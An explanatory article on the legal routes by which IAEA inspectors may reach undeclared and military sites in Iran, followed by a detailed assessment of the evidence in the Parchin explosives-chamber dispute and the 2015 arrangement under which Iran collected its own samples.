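# Access to Undeclared and Military Sites in Iran, and the Parchin Controversy

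## What gives inspectors the right to enter a site that Iran has not declared?

The dispute over access to undeclared and military sites in Iran concerns where international nuclear inspectors may go, for what reasons and how quickly. It began in 2002, when the outside world learned that Iran had been building nuclear facilities in secret. The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body in Vienna linked to the United Nations. The best-known site in the dispute is Parchin, a military complex southeast of Tehran where the IAEA suspected that Iran had carried out explosives work for a nuclear weapon. Parchin was an undeclared site, meaning that Iran had never reported it to the IAEA as having nuclear material or related activity.

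Inspectors' legal right to enter an undeclared site depends on three documents: Iran's 1974 safeguards agreement, a protocol to it that Iran signed in 2003 but never brought into force, and the 2015 nuclear deal. Each offered a different route to access, but none allowed inspectors to enter if Iran refused.

### Declared material and undeclared activity

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Iran's agreement follows a model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

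Most of the work under such an agreement is auditing. The state reports how much uranium and plutonium it holds and where. Inspectors compare those reports with each plant's records, count and measure the material, and use seals and cameras to watch it between visits. For routine inspections, they may enter only "strategic points" that the state and the IAEA have agreed on in advance. An audit can reveal that material is missing from a declared plant, but it is a poor way to find an undeclared one. The safeguards analysts Hibbs and Persbo (2015) note in *Verification in Iran* that Iraq exploited this weakness before the 1991 Gulf War by building a secret weapons infrastructure.

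Paragraph 2 of the model safeguards agreement gives the IAEA the right and obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* makes explicit that this scope is not limited to what the state has declared. Inspectors therefore have to check whether a declaration is correct, meaning that the listed material is really there, and whether it is complete, meaning that nothing has been left out. In 1993 the IAEA began a reform program to get better at judging completeness. It could carry out some of the new measures under its existing authority. Those that needed new consent from states became the Model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's Board approved in May 1997. The IAEA describes the protocol's main purpose as providing assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities.

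The IAEA's Director General runs the inspection staff, while its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, decides what to do when a state does not cooperate. The Board can find a state in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The IAEA has no police force, so reporting a state to the Council is the strongest action it can take.

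### Special inspections under the safeguards agreement

The oldest route is the special inspection. Under Article 73 of Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA (*INFCIRC/214*), the agency may carry one out if it considers that the information it has, including Iran's explanations and the results of routine inspections, "is not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". Only the IAEA may start the process. The threshold is low on paper, because the IAEA decides for itself whether it knows enough and need not show that Iran has broken a rule, or even that nuclear material is at the site.

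Article 77 weakens this power considerably. When circumstances may lead to a special inspection, Iran and the IAEA must consult "forthwith", and the IAEA may then obtain access to additional locations "in agreement with the Government of Iran". The consultations have no deadline. Article 83 requires the IAEA to give notice of its inspectors' arrival "as promptly as possible" after these consultations, so the notice period depends on how they go.

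If Iran refuses access, the slow option is to treat the refusal as a dispute about what the agreement means. Iran may ask the Board to consider the question, and either side may take it to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decision binds both. The Board can act faster under Article 18. After a report from the Director General, it may decide that some action by Iran is "essential and urgent" for verifying that nuclear material has not gone into weapons, and may call on Iran to take that action without delay, even during a dispute procedure. Under paragraph 19 of the model agreement, if the Board finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no diversion has taken place, it may report the matter to the Security Council, and the state cannot take that finding to arbitration.

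The Board used this language against Iran in November 2022, when it decided that it was "essential and urgent" for Iran to explain uranium particles at three undeclared locations and to provide the access the IAEA needed (IAEA 2023). Formal special inspections are much rarer; North Korea refused one in 1993. Hibbs and Persbo did not expect the IAEA to try one in Iran while the nuclear deal was in force, because it would have had to negotiate the inspection with Iran anyway.

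### Complementary access under the Additional Protocol

An Additional Protocol widens what a state must report and where inspectors may go. Entry under it is called complementary access. Article 5 of the model text, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints in its briefing book on the treaty, distinguishes between kinds of place that public argument tends to blur together.

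Inspectors may selectively visit any place on a declared nuclear site simply to check that nothing undeclared is there. They may also visit places that the state has reported under the Protocol but that hold no nuclear material, such as workshops that make centrifuge parts. Access to a site like Parchin comes under Article 5.c, which provides for environmental sampling at "any location specified by the Agency." For these samples, inspectors wipe surfaces or collect soil, water, air or vegetation to look for microscopic traces of nuclear material. The IAEA uses the results to judge whether undeclared nuclear material or activity has been present.

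Here too only the IAEA may make the request. For a location under Article 5.c, it must have a question about whether the state's declaration is correct and complete, or have found an inconsistency in it. It must give at least 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and what the inspectors plan to do there. The IAEA can't use the shorter notice of two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances, for an undeclared location. That notice applies only to places on a declared site where inspectors are already carrying out an inspection or checking the design of a facility.

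The IAEA must normally give the state an opportunity to clear up the question before requesting access, unless it considers that the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Letters and meetings about a suspect site may therefore go on for a long time before the 24-hour notice period begins. Article 6 also limits what inspectors may do on arrival. They must take environmental samples first, and may go on to visual observation and radiation measurements at that location only if the results leave the question open. On a strict reading, this means inspectors have no right to look around an undeclared site until the laboratory has reported.

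A state that is "unable" to provide access under Article 5.c of the Additional Protocol must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA without delay, at adjacent locations or by other means. The Protocol has no tribunal or penalty for a state that can provide access but refuses. But Article 1 applies the safeguards agreement's provisions to the Protocol wherever the two are compatible, so a refusal goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors, as a refused special inspection does.

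Under Article 7, a state can also request managed access, which lets it admit inspectors without showing them everything. The state and the IAEA arrange terms that keep sensitive information from spreading or meet safety and security requirements. Those terms must still allow inspectors to do the work needed to give credible assurance that the place holds no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

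### The nuclear deal and its access procedure

Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in Vienna on July 14, 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. These included 15-year caps on uranium enrichment, at 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent considered weapons-grade, and on its stockpile of enriched uranium, at 300 kilograms. The Security Council endorsed the deal six days later in Resolution 2231 (Samore, 2015, *The Iran Nuclear Deal*). President Donald Trump refused to certify the deal to Congress in October 2017 and withdrew the United States from it in May 2018. The other parties stayed in, but Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In November 2025, Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA,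 described the JCPOA as defunct (Rauf, 2025, *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*).

The IAEA was never a party to the JCPOA, but it carried out the inspections, and the deal gave it an additional procedure for undeclared locations. The rules are in paragraphs 74 to 78 of Annex I (full text in The Iran Primer's *The Final Deal*, 2015). Again, only the IAEA could start the process, so a government that suspected a site had to persuade it to act. The IAEA then had to tell Iran the basis for its concern and ask for clarification. If Iran's explanation did not settle the matter, the IAEA could request access, giving its reasons in writing and making relevant information available, and Iran could propose another way to resolve the concern.

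Up to this point the procedure resembles complementary access with more paperwork. Unlike complementary access, however, it let the IAEA ask about "activities inconsistent with the JCPOA" as well as about undeclared nuclear material. Iran had promised in the deal to refrain from some work that need not involve nuclear material, such as computer modeling of nuclear explosive devices. The better-known difference was a deadline. A dispute that Iran and the IAEA could not settle went to an eight-member Joint Commission of the parties, and the whole process was to end within 24 days.

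The JCPOA also changed the consequences of refusing access. Under the safeguards agreement, these depend on a majority of the Board and then on the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto new sanctions. Under the JCPOA, a single dissatisfied power could act to bring back the earlier UN sanctions, as the Arms Control Association's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. This mechanism, known as snapback, was a much stronger threat than anything the IAEA had. But Hibbs and Persbo pointed out that restoring sanctions might end the whole agreement, so a government that used snapback over one closed building would have put every other limit on Iran's program at risk. Hibbs and Persbo also noted that Iran would have less to lose by refusing access once it had received most of its sanctions relief.

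The procedure was to last 15 years. It added to the older routes without changing them. Under paragraph 74, it is "without prejudice" to the safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol.

### Military sites

Neither the safeguards agreement nor the Additional Protocol exempts military sites as a class. Article 77 of Iran's agreement refers to additional "locations", and Article 5.c of the Protocol refers to "any location". The Arms Control Association also reads the Protocol as a basis for requesting access to undeclared sites, "including military areas".

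The nearest thing to an exemption for military sites is paragraph 14 of the model agreement. It lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use that the state has not promised to avoid; the standard example is submarine propulsion. The state must first inform the IAEA and make an arrangement with it. Because the paragraph covers only material, it does not close a base to inspectors. Iran also obtained a promise, in paragraph 74 of the JCPOA's Annex I, that nobody would use access requests to interfere with its military or "other national security activities". That promise restricts the purpose of a request but not the places the IAEA may name.

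These texts do give Iran some grounds to limit access, though. Inspectors need its agreement to visit extra locations under Article 77, whoever owns them. Managed access under Article 7 may protect proliferation-sensitive and commercial information, safety and physical protection, but the list does not include military secrets as such. A government worried about exposing conventional weapons at a suspect site has to fit that concern under one of the listed headings or negotiate separately.

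### Which rules applied when

Iran's obligations have changed four times since the safeguards agreement entered into force.

| Period | Legal routes to an undeclared site in Iran |
|---|---|
| May 1974 to December 2003 | Special inspection |
| December 2003 to February 2006 | Special inspection; complementary access, which Iran granted voluntarily |
| February 2006 to January 2016 | Special inspection |
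| January 2016 to February 2021 | Special inspection; complementary access; JCPOA procedure |
| From February 2021 | Special inspection; JCPOA procedure, on paper, until the deal collapsed in 2025 |

The table shows the Additional Protocol applying at some times and not at others because Iran has never brought it into force. Iran signed it on December 18, 2003, but the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' status list for the end of 2025 gives no date of entry into force for Iran, while 144 states have brought the Protocol into force. Article 17 lets a state apply the Protocol provisionally in the meantime, and Iran agreed in the JCPOA to do so and to seek ratification in 2023. According to Hibbs and Persbo, the six powers did not insist on a firm duty to ratify and bet that trade and sanctions relief would persuade Iran to do it. Iran stopped applying the Protocol in February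 2021, more than two years after the United States reimposed sanctions.

The safeguards agreement has stayed in force throughout. In a September 2025 statement that Rauf quotes, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi called it "the sole legally binding treaty" on safeguards between Iran and the IAEA. For undeclared sites, inspectors therefore had only special inspections and whatever access Iran chose to allow.

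Inspectors had been in the same position during the main dispute over Parchin, from 2012 to 2015. The JCPOA set December 15, 2015 as the date for the IAEA's final assessment of Iran's suspected weapons work, but Iran did not have to apply the Protocol again until the following month. Hibbs and Persbo foresaw that the IAEA would therefore have to rely on the safeguards agreement and ad hoc permission from Iran for access to any place, person or document it needed in that investigation.

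## What was Iran suspected of doing at Parchin, and how strong is the evidence?

Iran's military industry develops and makes ammunition, rockets and high explosives at the Parchin complex, about 30 kilometers from Tehran, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran Should Grant Further Access to Parchin*. The complex covers about 40 square kilometers of desert and mountains and has hundreds of buildings. The dispute of 2012 to 2015 focused on one of them, a plain rectangular hall near a highway.

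The IAEA (2011) made the allegation public that November in an annex to its regular report on Iran. Member states had told the agency that Iran built a large vessel for explosive experiments, installed it at Parchin in 2000 and put up a building around it. Iran later raised an earth berm between this building and its neighbor, which the IAEA took as a sign that the vessel was probably for high explosives. The agency also had commercial satellite images "consistent with this information". It concluded from a foreign expert's publication and other evidence that the vessel could contain the detonation of up to 70 kilograms of high explosives.

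The vessel was one item in a much longer file. The IAEA believed that Iran had run a structured weapons program, called the AMAD Plan, until senior officials halted it in late 2003. The agency judged the information behind the file to be "overall, credible". Iran said the documents were forgeries.

### Hydrodynamic tests and the reason for a steel vessel

In an implosion bomb, a shell of conventional explosive surrounds a core of highly enriched uranium or plutonium. If the shell detonates evenly over its whole surface, the shock wave squeezes the core until it is dense enough for a growing chain reaction. Designers can simulate this on a computer, but they also need to test whether the core is squeezed symmetrically, so they detonate the explosive around a harmless substitute for the core and record the result with high-speed cameras and flash X-rays. The experiment is called a hydrodynamic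 test because metal under such pressure flows and mixes like a fluid.

Such a test does not always involve uranium. The substitute core can be natural uranium, which is dense but cannot produce a nuclear explosion in such a device, or another heavy metal. The IAEA had information that Iran had made simulated bomb components from tungsten. Uranium can also come from a neutron initiator, a small device at the center of the bomb that releases a burst of neutrons to start the chain reaction. Some tests of the explosive need no core at all. In a 2003 experiment that the IAEA placed at Marivan, not Parchin, Iran allegedly detonated a hemispherical shell of explosive and used optical fibers to record the light on its inner surface. Finding no uranium in samples from a test site would therefore not rule out weapons work there.

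An explosion in the open scatters whatever was in the device, and uranium particles can persist for years. The IAEA pointed out that testing in a chamber, or with a substitute material, could keep nuclear material from contaminating the site. A chamber also has an innocent use in making microscopic diamonds, which can form from carbon when explosives detonate and have to be collected in a closed vessel.

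News reports identified the foreign expert, who had worked in both fields, as Vyacheslav Danilenko. He had spent much of his career in the Soviet nuclear weapons program. The IAEA established, partly by interviewing him, that he was in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002, ostensibly to help the country make these "nanodiamonds", and that he also lectured there on explosion physics. Porter (2011) reported in *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* that Danilenko denied any part in building the chamber.

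### The two visits of 2005

The IAEA was interested in Parchin before the allegation about the vessel arose. In the early 2000s a member state told the agency that Iran was testing high explosives there, possibly together with nuclear material. By 2004 the United States was publicly pressing the agency to investigate, and a US official complained that it seemed reluctant to push Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Pushes IAEA to Probe Suspected Iranian Nuclear Site*.

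In October 2004, the IAEA proposed terms for a visit to Parchin that would meet Iran's security concerns, and Iran agreed on January 7, 2005. Goldschmidt (2005), in *Statement by Deputy Director General Goldschmidt*, told the Board that the inspectors had identified four areas of interest and Iran let them pick one. Iran then asked them to keep the number of buildings small, and they picked five. Within those limits, they moved freely and took environmental samples. They saw no relevant dual-use equipment (equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses), and the samples later showed no sign of nuclear material.

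The inspectors also asked to see a second area before the end of February. Iran refused in a note of February 27, saying that the agency's expectations at Parchin "are fulfilled". It relented in the fall. Dawn's *UN inspectors visit Iranian site* (2005) reported that Olli Heinonen, the IAEA's head of safeguards, went to Parchin with two other inspectors on November 1, 2005. The IAEA (2006) again reported nothing unusual in the buildings and no nuclear material in the samples.

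Iran was applying the Additional Protocol voluntarily at the time, but the IAEA treated both trips as "transparency visits", which depended on Iran's goodwill. The agency acknowledged in 2006 that it had only limited legal authority to investigate possible weapons work unless the work had some link to nuclear material. It therefore could not easily insist on seeing more buildings.

Inspectors did not go near the suspected vessel on either visit. They had chosen their areas of interest from the satellite images they had in 2005, and none of those areas included the hall, which the agency located only in March 2011. The clean samples are good evidence about the buildings inspectors entered, but they provide no evidence about the hall.

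Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer and former IAEA director who became the best-known critic of the Parchin allegation, harshly criticized the 2005 visits for another reason. In *Inspection Priorities at Parchin*, he wrote that nobody qualified could tour a military explosives works and notice no "unusual activities". He was criticizing the IAEA, but his point also weakens Iran's later argument that the visits had settled the matter.

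### Iran's refusals from 2012

In January 2012, the IAEA told Iran which location at Parchin it had in mind. Its officials asked to visit Parchin during talks in Tehran at the end of that month and again on February 20 and 21, and the IAEA (2012) announced afterwards that Iran had refused. In September 2012, the Board called on Iran to provide the access as a first step. Security Council Resolution 1929 had already required Iran in 2010 to give access "without delay" to all sites the IAEA requested, but Iran considered the Council's resolutions on its nuclear program illegal. Ten rounds of talks up to May 2013 produced no agreement. Inspectors still had not entered the hall when Iran and the IAEA signed a "road-map" for closing the file on July 14, 2015.

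Iran gave its reasons in a note in the IAEA's *Communications dated 18 March 2013 received from the Permanent Mission* (2013). The agency had been to Parchin twice, and according to Iran a senior IAEA official had then declared the issue concluded and "part of history". Iran said it could not keep granting access because Parchin was a military site and visits took time to arrange. It said the IAEA should therefore combine all its related questions, after which Iran would open the site once more.

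Iran also complained about procedure. By its account, Iran and the IAEA had agreed in Vienna in mid-February 2012 to settle the terms of the whole investigation first and leave Parchin until after the Board's March meeting, but the IAEA's team then asked for access to Parchin anyway, on the Director General's instructions. Iran objected that the agency would not hand over the documents behind its accusations, and that a sensitive military base was outside the agency's mandate. Iran cited its offer of a visit to Marivan, which the IAEA had declined, as proof of good faith.

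The first of these reasons is wrong, because nobody had inspected the hall. The demand for agreed terms deserves more sympathy. *The International Atomic Energy Agency and Parchin*, Kelley's January 2013 essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traces the dispute to whether issues could be closed for good. Iran wanted each one closed once it had taken the agreed steps, but the IAEA would not promise that, because new evidence might raise new questions. Both sides could point to Parchin for support. Iran had let inspectors in twice, and seven years later the IAEA asked to see another building. But if the IAEA had formally closed the matter in 2005, it would have done so without inspecting the building it later asked to see.

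### What satellites saw after the request

From February 2005 to January 2012, satellite images showed "virtually no activity" at or near the hall, according to the IAEA (2012). Activity began as soon as the agency asked to visit. From February 2012, the images showed large amounts of liquid running out of the building, equipment outside it, and vehicles. Workers removed fixtures from its exterior. By May they had demolished five other buildings or structures, removed power lines, fences and every paved road, and scraped and reshaped the ground over a wide area. In August a covering hid the hall. The work later extended to the outer walls and part of the roof.

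Iran wrote to the IAEA on August 29, 2012 that the activities had nothing to do with the location in question. Its foreign minister, Ali Akbar Salehi, argued that the accusation made no technical sense because nobody could clean up the evidence of a nuclear-linked test, according to Iran Watch's *Minister of Foreign Affairs Ali Akbar Salehi Comments* (2012).

Outside analysts disagreed over whether this was sanitization, the removal of traces by cleaning or rebuilding. David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security, which followed the site closely, believed it was. The institute's *New Phase of Suspect Activity at Parchin Site* suggested that the coverings might hide further cleaning or contain contaminated debris during demolition.

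Kelley thought the work was a renovation. He identified the bright pink "tarpaulins" in the pictures as sheets of foam insulation, which workers had put on two buildings before replacing their roofs. He could find only one demolished outbuilding, probably a garage in the way of a new road. The bulldozing covered about 25 hectares, including a field 500 meters from the hall, but barely touched the ground immediately west of the hall. Kelley argued that anyone removing contamination would have cleared the soil on every side of it.

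The argument about soil is weaker than it looks. Kelley explained in the same essay that soil is a poor place to search for traces of uranium, because all soil contains natural uranium, and that inspectors would take their samples indoors. Someone hiding traces who knew this would concentrate on the building, and the liquid run-off and the new walls and roof all involved the building. The timing is also suspicious, because the site had been inactive for seven years until the IAEA asked to see it.

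Kelley acknowledged in 2013 that the work was "provocative and unhelpful". By September 2015, his theory was that Iran was probably testing how well the IAEA could read satellite images and whether it had any real evidence. Deliberate cleaning is a more likely explanation, though no image can show what Iran hoped to remove. The work did the same damage to the inspection under either explanation.

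### Kelley's case against the vessel

Kelley had stronger arguments about the vessel itself. He had spent his career in American nuclear weapons work and had led IAEA inspections related to weapons in Iraq, South Africa and Libya. He set out his arguments most fully in *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin?*, which he dated September 30, 2015, ten days after the IAEA first entered the hall.

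Kelley first questioned the vessel's purpose, calling it "a white elephant" if it existed at all. He argued that countries developing a first bomb have normally tested their explosives outdoors, and that when they needed to hide a large explosion they could use a tunnel, as Pakistan did in the 1980s. He said a tunnel complex about 5 kilometers from the hall would have served better. He also thought the vessel was the wrong size, because early research on a neutron initiator takes a very small charge and a few grams of uranium, while a full-scale test would be too powerful for the vessel. The experiments with explosive hemispheres that the IAEA described do not use uranium, he added, so there would be nothing radioactive to contain.

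Kelley also doubted that Iran could have built the chamber. The intelligence described a cylinder about 19 meters long and 4.6 meters across. Based on Soviet chambers, he estimated that it would contain about 200 tonnes of steel, with a further 700 tonnes of reinforced concrete around part of it. Few countries can make steel vessels that large, and he saw no sign that the alleged manufacturer, a factory in Arak, could. Danilenko had written of designing such a chamber in 1999 and 2000, which would have left almost no time to make it if Iran installed it in 2000.

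Removing the vessel would have been as hard. Workers would have had to break up the concrete cell by cell, cut the steel inside it, cut the vessel into perhaps 200 pieces, and truck them away. American satellites could photograph the site several times a day, but nobody had reported seeing this from space.

Kelley also questioned the source of the story. In 2012 the Associated Press published a computer drawing of the vessel, based on the account of someone who claimed to have been inside the building. In *Cutting Through the Fog on 'Possible Military Dimensions' to Iran's Nuclear Programme*, Kelley (2015) noted that the drawing shows four fins running along the vessel's length. These would not strengthen it, because reinforcement against a blast has to go around a cylinder. He traced the fins to a blurred photograph, in a book by Danilenko, of a smaller chamber resting on long wooden timbers.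 He argued that an artist copying the photograph had mistaken a timber for a fin and added three more. The supposed eyewitness also gave dimensions that matched the book almost to the centimeter.

The IAEA had treated Danilenko's published design as independent support for what member states told it. If Kelley was right about the drawing, someone may have used Danilenko's book to compose the intelligence, in which case the match between them proved nothing. The witness's dates are another reason for caution. According to Iran Times, the person claimed that Iran carried out tests in the chamber in 2003, 2005 and 2006. But the IAEA had information that the building was in use only until late 2003, and its satellite images showed almost no activity there from February 2005.

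Some of Kelley's own figures were imprecise, though. In 2013 he said the vessel weighed more than 300 tonnes, 50 percent more than he estimated in 2015. His case also rested mostly on what a sensible weapons program would do. That is a good reason to demand better evidence, but it doesn't settle the question, because governments sometimes build expensive things of little use.

### The photographs and documents from Tehran

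Better evidence arrived in 2018, when Israel released part of an archive it had seized in Tehran. *New Information about the Parchin Site* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2018) analyzes the material about Parchin. Heinonen, who had visited the complex for the IAEA in 2005, co-wrote the report. It is the closest thing to a reply to Kelley, although it does not address his objections one by one.

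The suspect hall appears in the Iranian documents as Taleghan 1. The archive includes photographs of its exterior and of a large steel chamber inside, partly enclosed in a block of concrete. Albright and colleagues compared the exterior with satellite images taken before 2012 and found the same concrete-faced berm, gray door, covered tank, pair of vents, and driveway with a manhole. They linked the interior to the exterior by the position of the doors and the color of the pipes. The chamber stands slightly off the building's center line, and a satellite image from 2000, early in the construction, shows the same offset.

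Kelley had also objected, in a comment for SIPRI, that outsiders could not check the claim about a cylinder because the earliest commercial satellite image showed only a finished building. The picture from 2000 filled that gap. Other photographs show workers making a large chamber in a factory, which the authors identified as probably the one in Arak. This identification is tentative because it matches the inside of one building to the outside of another.

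An Iranian safety report describes a test in the chamber on February 15, 2003. Staff detonated a device containing a "raw material", which the report at one point calls "U". Monitors measured no radiation outside the chamber. The staff rinsed the interior with its built-in shower, waited 24 hours and opened the door. Toxic gases from the explosive then leaked into the hall because the ventilation was too weak. Someone in protective gear collected the waste and took samples. The uranium levels were above normal background but within the American safety limits the safety manager used as a guide. The manager approved the chamber for regular tests, as long as nobody used the shower.

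The same report includes instructions for repeating "neutron source tests", and slides from May 2003 show neutron detectors next to the chamber. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran was testing a neutron initiator made of uranium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. When explosives compress this compound, some of the deuterium nuclei fuse and give off neutrons. Albright and colleagues also described a later Iranian plan, which they considered increasingly likely to be genuine, to replace the uranium with titanium, partly to avoid contamination.

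If the documents are genuine, they answer Kelley's question about the vessel's purpose. He had said the vessel was too large for initiator tests, but a small charge fits in a large chamber, and Iran had a reason to contain the tests because they used uranium. The documents also make the timeline a little more plausible. The chamber was ready for regular use only in early 2003, and Danilenko had been in Iran since about 1996, so the design may have begun earlier than his account suggests. How Iran made such a vessel by 2000 remains unexplained.

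The archive also drew attention to a second hall nearby, Taleghan 2, which the IAEA had not visited. According to Israeli officials, it held a smaller explosives chamber and a flash X-ray machine for photographing hemispherical charges as they detonated. One would expect this equipment for hydrodynamic tests, and it suggests that inspectors had focused on only half of the installation. Iran also rebuilt this hall after 2012.

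All this material reached the public through Israel, which had a strong interest in discrediting Iran and chose what to release. It published five slides from a presentation of at least ten. Albright and colleagues relied partly on interviews with Israeli officials and wrote that the IAEA still had to vet the archive. The match with the satellite images makes a crude forgery unlikely, because a forger would have had to reproduce many small features of a building that Iran had since altered. But the images can help verify only the material about the building and, less directly, the chamber, and they can't confirm a safety report about uranium.

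Kelley wrote all the criticisms described here before the photographs appeared. The photographs undercut his claim that the vessel never existed, but they don't answer his question about its removal. Albright and colleagues themselves wanted Iran to show inspectors the cut-up chambers, since it "must have put all of these items somewhere".

### What the IAEA concluded and what outsiders can check

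The IAEA had finished its investigation more than two years before Israel released the archive. *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) rejected Iran's claim that it had always used the hall to store chemicals for making explosives. The samples, which Iranian staff had collected, contained no explosive compounds or ingredients that would support this claim. Iran also disputed the agency's satellite images and produced its own aerial photograph. The IAEA then obtained new images from several sources, which again indicated that a large cylinder was at the spot in the summer of 2000.

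When the Director General walked through the hall on September 20, 2015, he found no cylinder inside. He saw signs of recent refurbishment, a floor with an unusual cross-section and a ventilation system that seemed incomplete. These observations are consistent with the removal of heavy equipment, but also with other building work. The IAEA found that Iran's activities since February 2012 had "seriously undermined" the agency's ability to verify what had happened there.

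The agency stated as its own assessment that Iran had done computer modeling of a nuclear explosive, but it was more cautious about Parchin. It wrote only that the available information "indicated" that Iran had installed the cylinder there, and it did not conclude that Iran had carried out hydrodynamic tests at the site. It also corrected its 2011 account of the Marivan experiment, which it now placed at a location called "Marivan" rather than in the region of that name. The correction gives some support to Kelley's warning about accepting intelligence too readily. It also makes the IAEA's refusal to visit Marivan weaker evidence than he thought, since Iran may have been offering access to the wrong place.

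The claims about Parchin therefore differ a good deal in strength:

| Claim | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The 2005 visits missed the suspect hall | The IAEA's own account | Established |
| Iran extensively altered the site after the 2012 request | Commercial satellite images | Established; Kelley disputed the extent and the motive |
| Iran did this to remove evidence | The timing and the work on the hall itself | Likely |
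| A large explosives chamber stood in the hall | Satellite images from 2000 and the archive photographs | Very likely |
| Iran tested a uranium neutron source in it in 2003 | Iranian documents that Israel supplied | Plausible, but outsiders cannot check it |
| Iran used flash X-rays on explosive tests in Taleghan 2 | Israeli photographs and briefings | Plausible, but outsiders cannot check it |

The last two claims matter most for judging how far Iran's weapons work had got. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that the work had not gone beyond "feasibility and scientific studies" and the acquisition of some relevant skills. Albright and colleagues argued that repeated tests with specialized neutron detectors amounted to more than that, and they urged the IAEA to return and take samples in every building. As of October 2018, the IAEA's reports did not indicate that it had gone back. Israel bombed Taleghan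 2 in October 2024, so inspectors can no longer examine the building intact. By then, Iran had probably removed the chamber and the X-ray machine, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taleghan 2*.

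## Could samples that Iran collected itself at Parchin be trusted?

In September 2015, Iranian technicians collected the IAEA's only samples from the suspect hall at Parchin, with no inspector in the building. The samples were probably authentic. But Iran had been altering the hall for more than three years, so even perfectly collected samples might show little about what it had once contained.

### The road-map of July 2015

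On July 14, 2015, the day Iran and the six powers concluded the nuclear deal, IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano and Ali Akbar Salehi, who by then headed Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, signed a road-map. By the end of the year, they aimed to settle every question the agency had raised in 2011 about possible weapons work.

The IAEA's *Road-map for the Clarification of Past and Present Outstanding Issues* (2015) gave Iran until August 15 to provide written explanations and documents. The IAEA had until September 15 to review them and send back questions. Experts would then meet in Tehran, and the whole process had to end by October 15, which left Amano two months to write a final assessment for the Board. Both sides kept to the timetable, and the IAEA sent its questions a week early. But the final date did not depend on the quality of Iran's answers, so Iran could meet every deadline without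 resolving any of the outstanding issues.

Parchin took up one sentence of the road-map, which mentioned a "separate arrangement" on the subject. Iran and the IAEA kept its text confidential.

### Secrecy and the US Congress

Congress was reviewing the nuclear deal that summer and could vote to disapprove it. Two Republicans, Mike Pompeo and Tom Cotton, visited the IAEA in Vienna and learned that they would not see the arrangement. At a Senate hearing in July, James Risch, another Republican, said that Iran would take its own samples. Bob Menendez, a Democrat, asked Secretary of State John Kerry whether this was true. According to Human Rights Voices, Kerry declined to answer directly in public.

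Amano's briefing to senators on August 5 made matters worse. Bob Corker, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, complained that Amano would not confirm that inspectors would get inside Parchin. Meanwhile, Wendy Sherman, a senior State Department official, told another committee that she had read the confidential arrangements and would describe them in a classified briefing, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Nuclear Watchdog's Visit Doesn't Reassure U.S. Senators* (2015). Legislators therefore had to judge the deal without being able to read terms that the administration had seen.

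Amano said he had a legal duty to protect the information. Hibbs and Shea (2015) defended him in *No, Iran is Not Allowed to Inspect Itself*. The IAEA has safeguards agreements with some 180 countries, all with similar confidentiality rules, and they argued that few governments would open their nuclear programs without those rules. They added that Congress would want Amano to refuse if Iran's parliament asked to see the agency's papers on the United States. Ed Royce, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2015), had already rejected this kind of argument in an earlier letter to Kerry, writing that withholding the text might be typical IAEA practice, but "there is nothing typical about the Iranian threat".

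Amano was right that he had a duty to keep the arrangement confidential, but Iran was free to publish it and chose not to. The secrecy protected Iran from embarrassment and damaged the IAEA's credibility.

On August 19 the Associated Press (AP) reported that Iran would "use its own inspectors" at Parchin, citing a draft its reporter had seen. The Christian Science Monitor's *UN to let Iran inspect alleged nuke work site, news service reports* carried the story. The AP then cut some details from its story and was criticized for this. On August 20 it published a transcript of the whole draft, which the Washington Examiner's *AP releases draft side deal between Iran and IAEA* (2015) reprinted.

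Under this draft, dated July 11, Iran would first give the IAEA photos and videos of agreed locations, "taking into account military concerns". It would then provide seven environmental samples from inside one building, plus samples from two points outside the complex. Iran would use its own "authenticated equipment", built to the agency's specifications, along with the agency's containers and seals. Afterwards Amano and his deputy for safeguards would visit "as a courtesy by Iran", and the two sides would hold a one-day technical meeting.

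There were reasons to doubt the draft. The AP had only been able to transcribe it, and the transcript gives the country's name as the "Islamic State of Iran". Cheryl Rofer, who had directed environmental cleanup programs at Los Alamos National Laboratory, found the draft suspiciously thin. In *How the AP Got the Iran Inspections Story Wrong* (Rofer 2015), she wrote that she expected any real agreement to include or mention a detailed sampling plan. The Lincoln Daily News reported that Amano called the AP's report "a misrepresentation", but the Wisconsin Project's *Parchin* pointed out that the agency did not dispute the draft's authenticity. What happened in September also followed the draft closely. The draft is probably a good guide to the main terms, with the detailed procedures set out somewhere else.

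The report did not change the outcome in Congress. Republicans cited it repeatedly, but Senate Democrats blocked the resolution of disapproval in September.

### From the wall to the laboratory

Inspectors normally collect swipe samples themselves, using kits that the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna packs in a clean room. Each kit contains two pairs of latex gloves, six to ten cotton swipes and zip-lock bags. According to the IAEA, inspectors open the kit only at the place they want to test. They wipe the surface, bag the swipes and put everything in an outer bag, which stays sealed until it reaches the agency. The IAEA maintains a chain of custody from the first wipe, which means it controls or accounts for the sample at all times so that nobody can open or swap it unnoticed.

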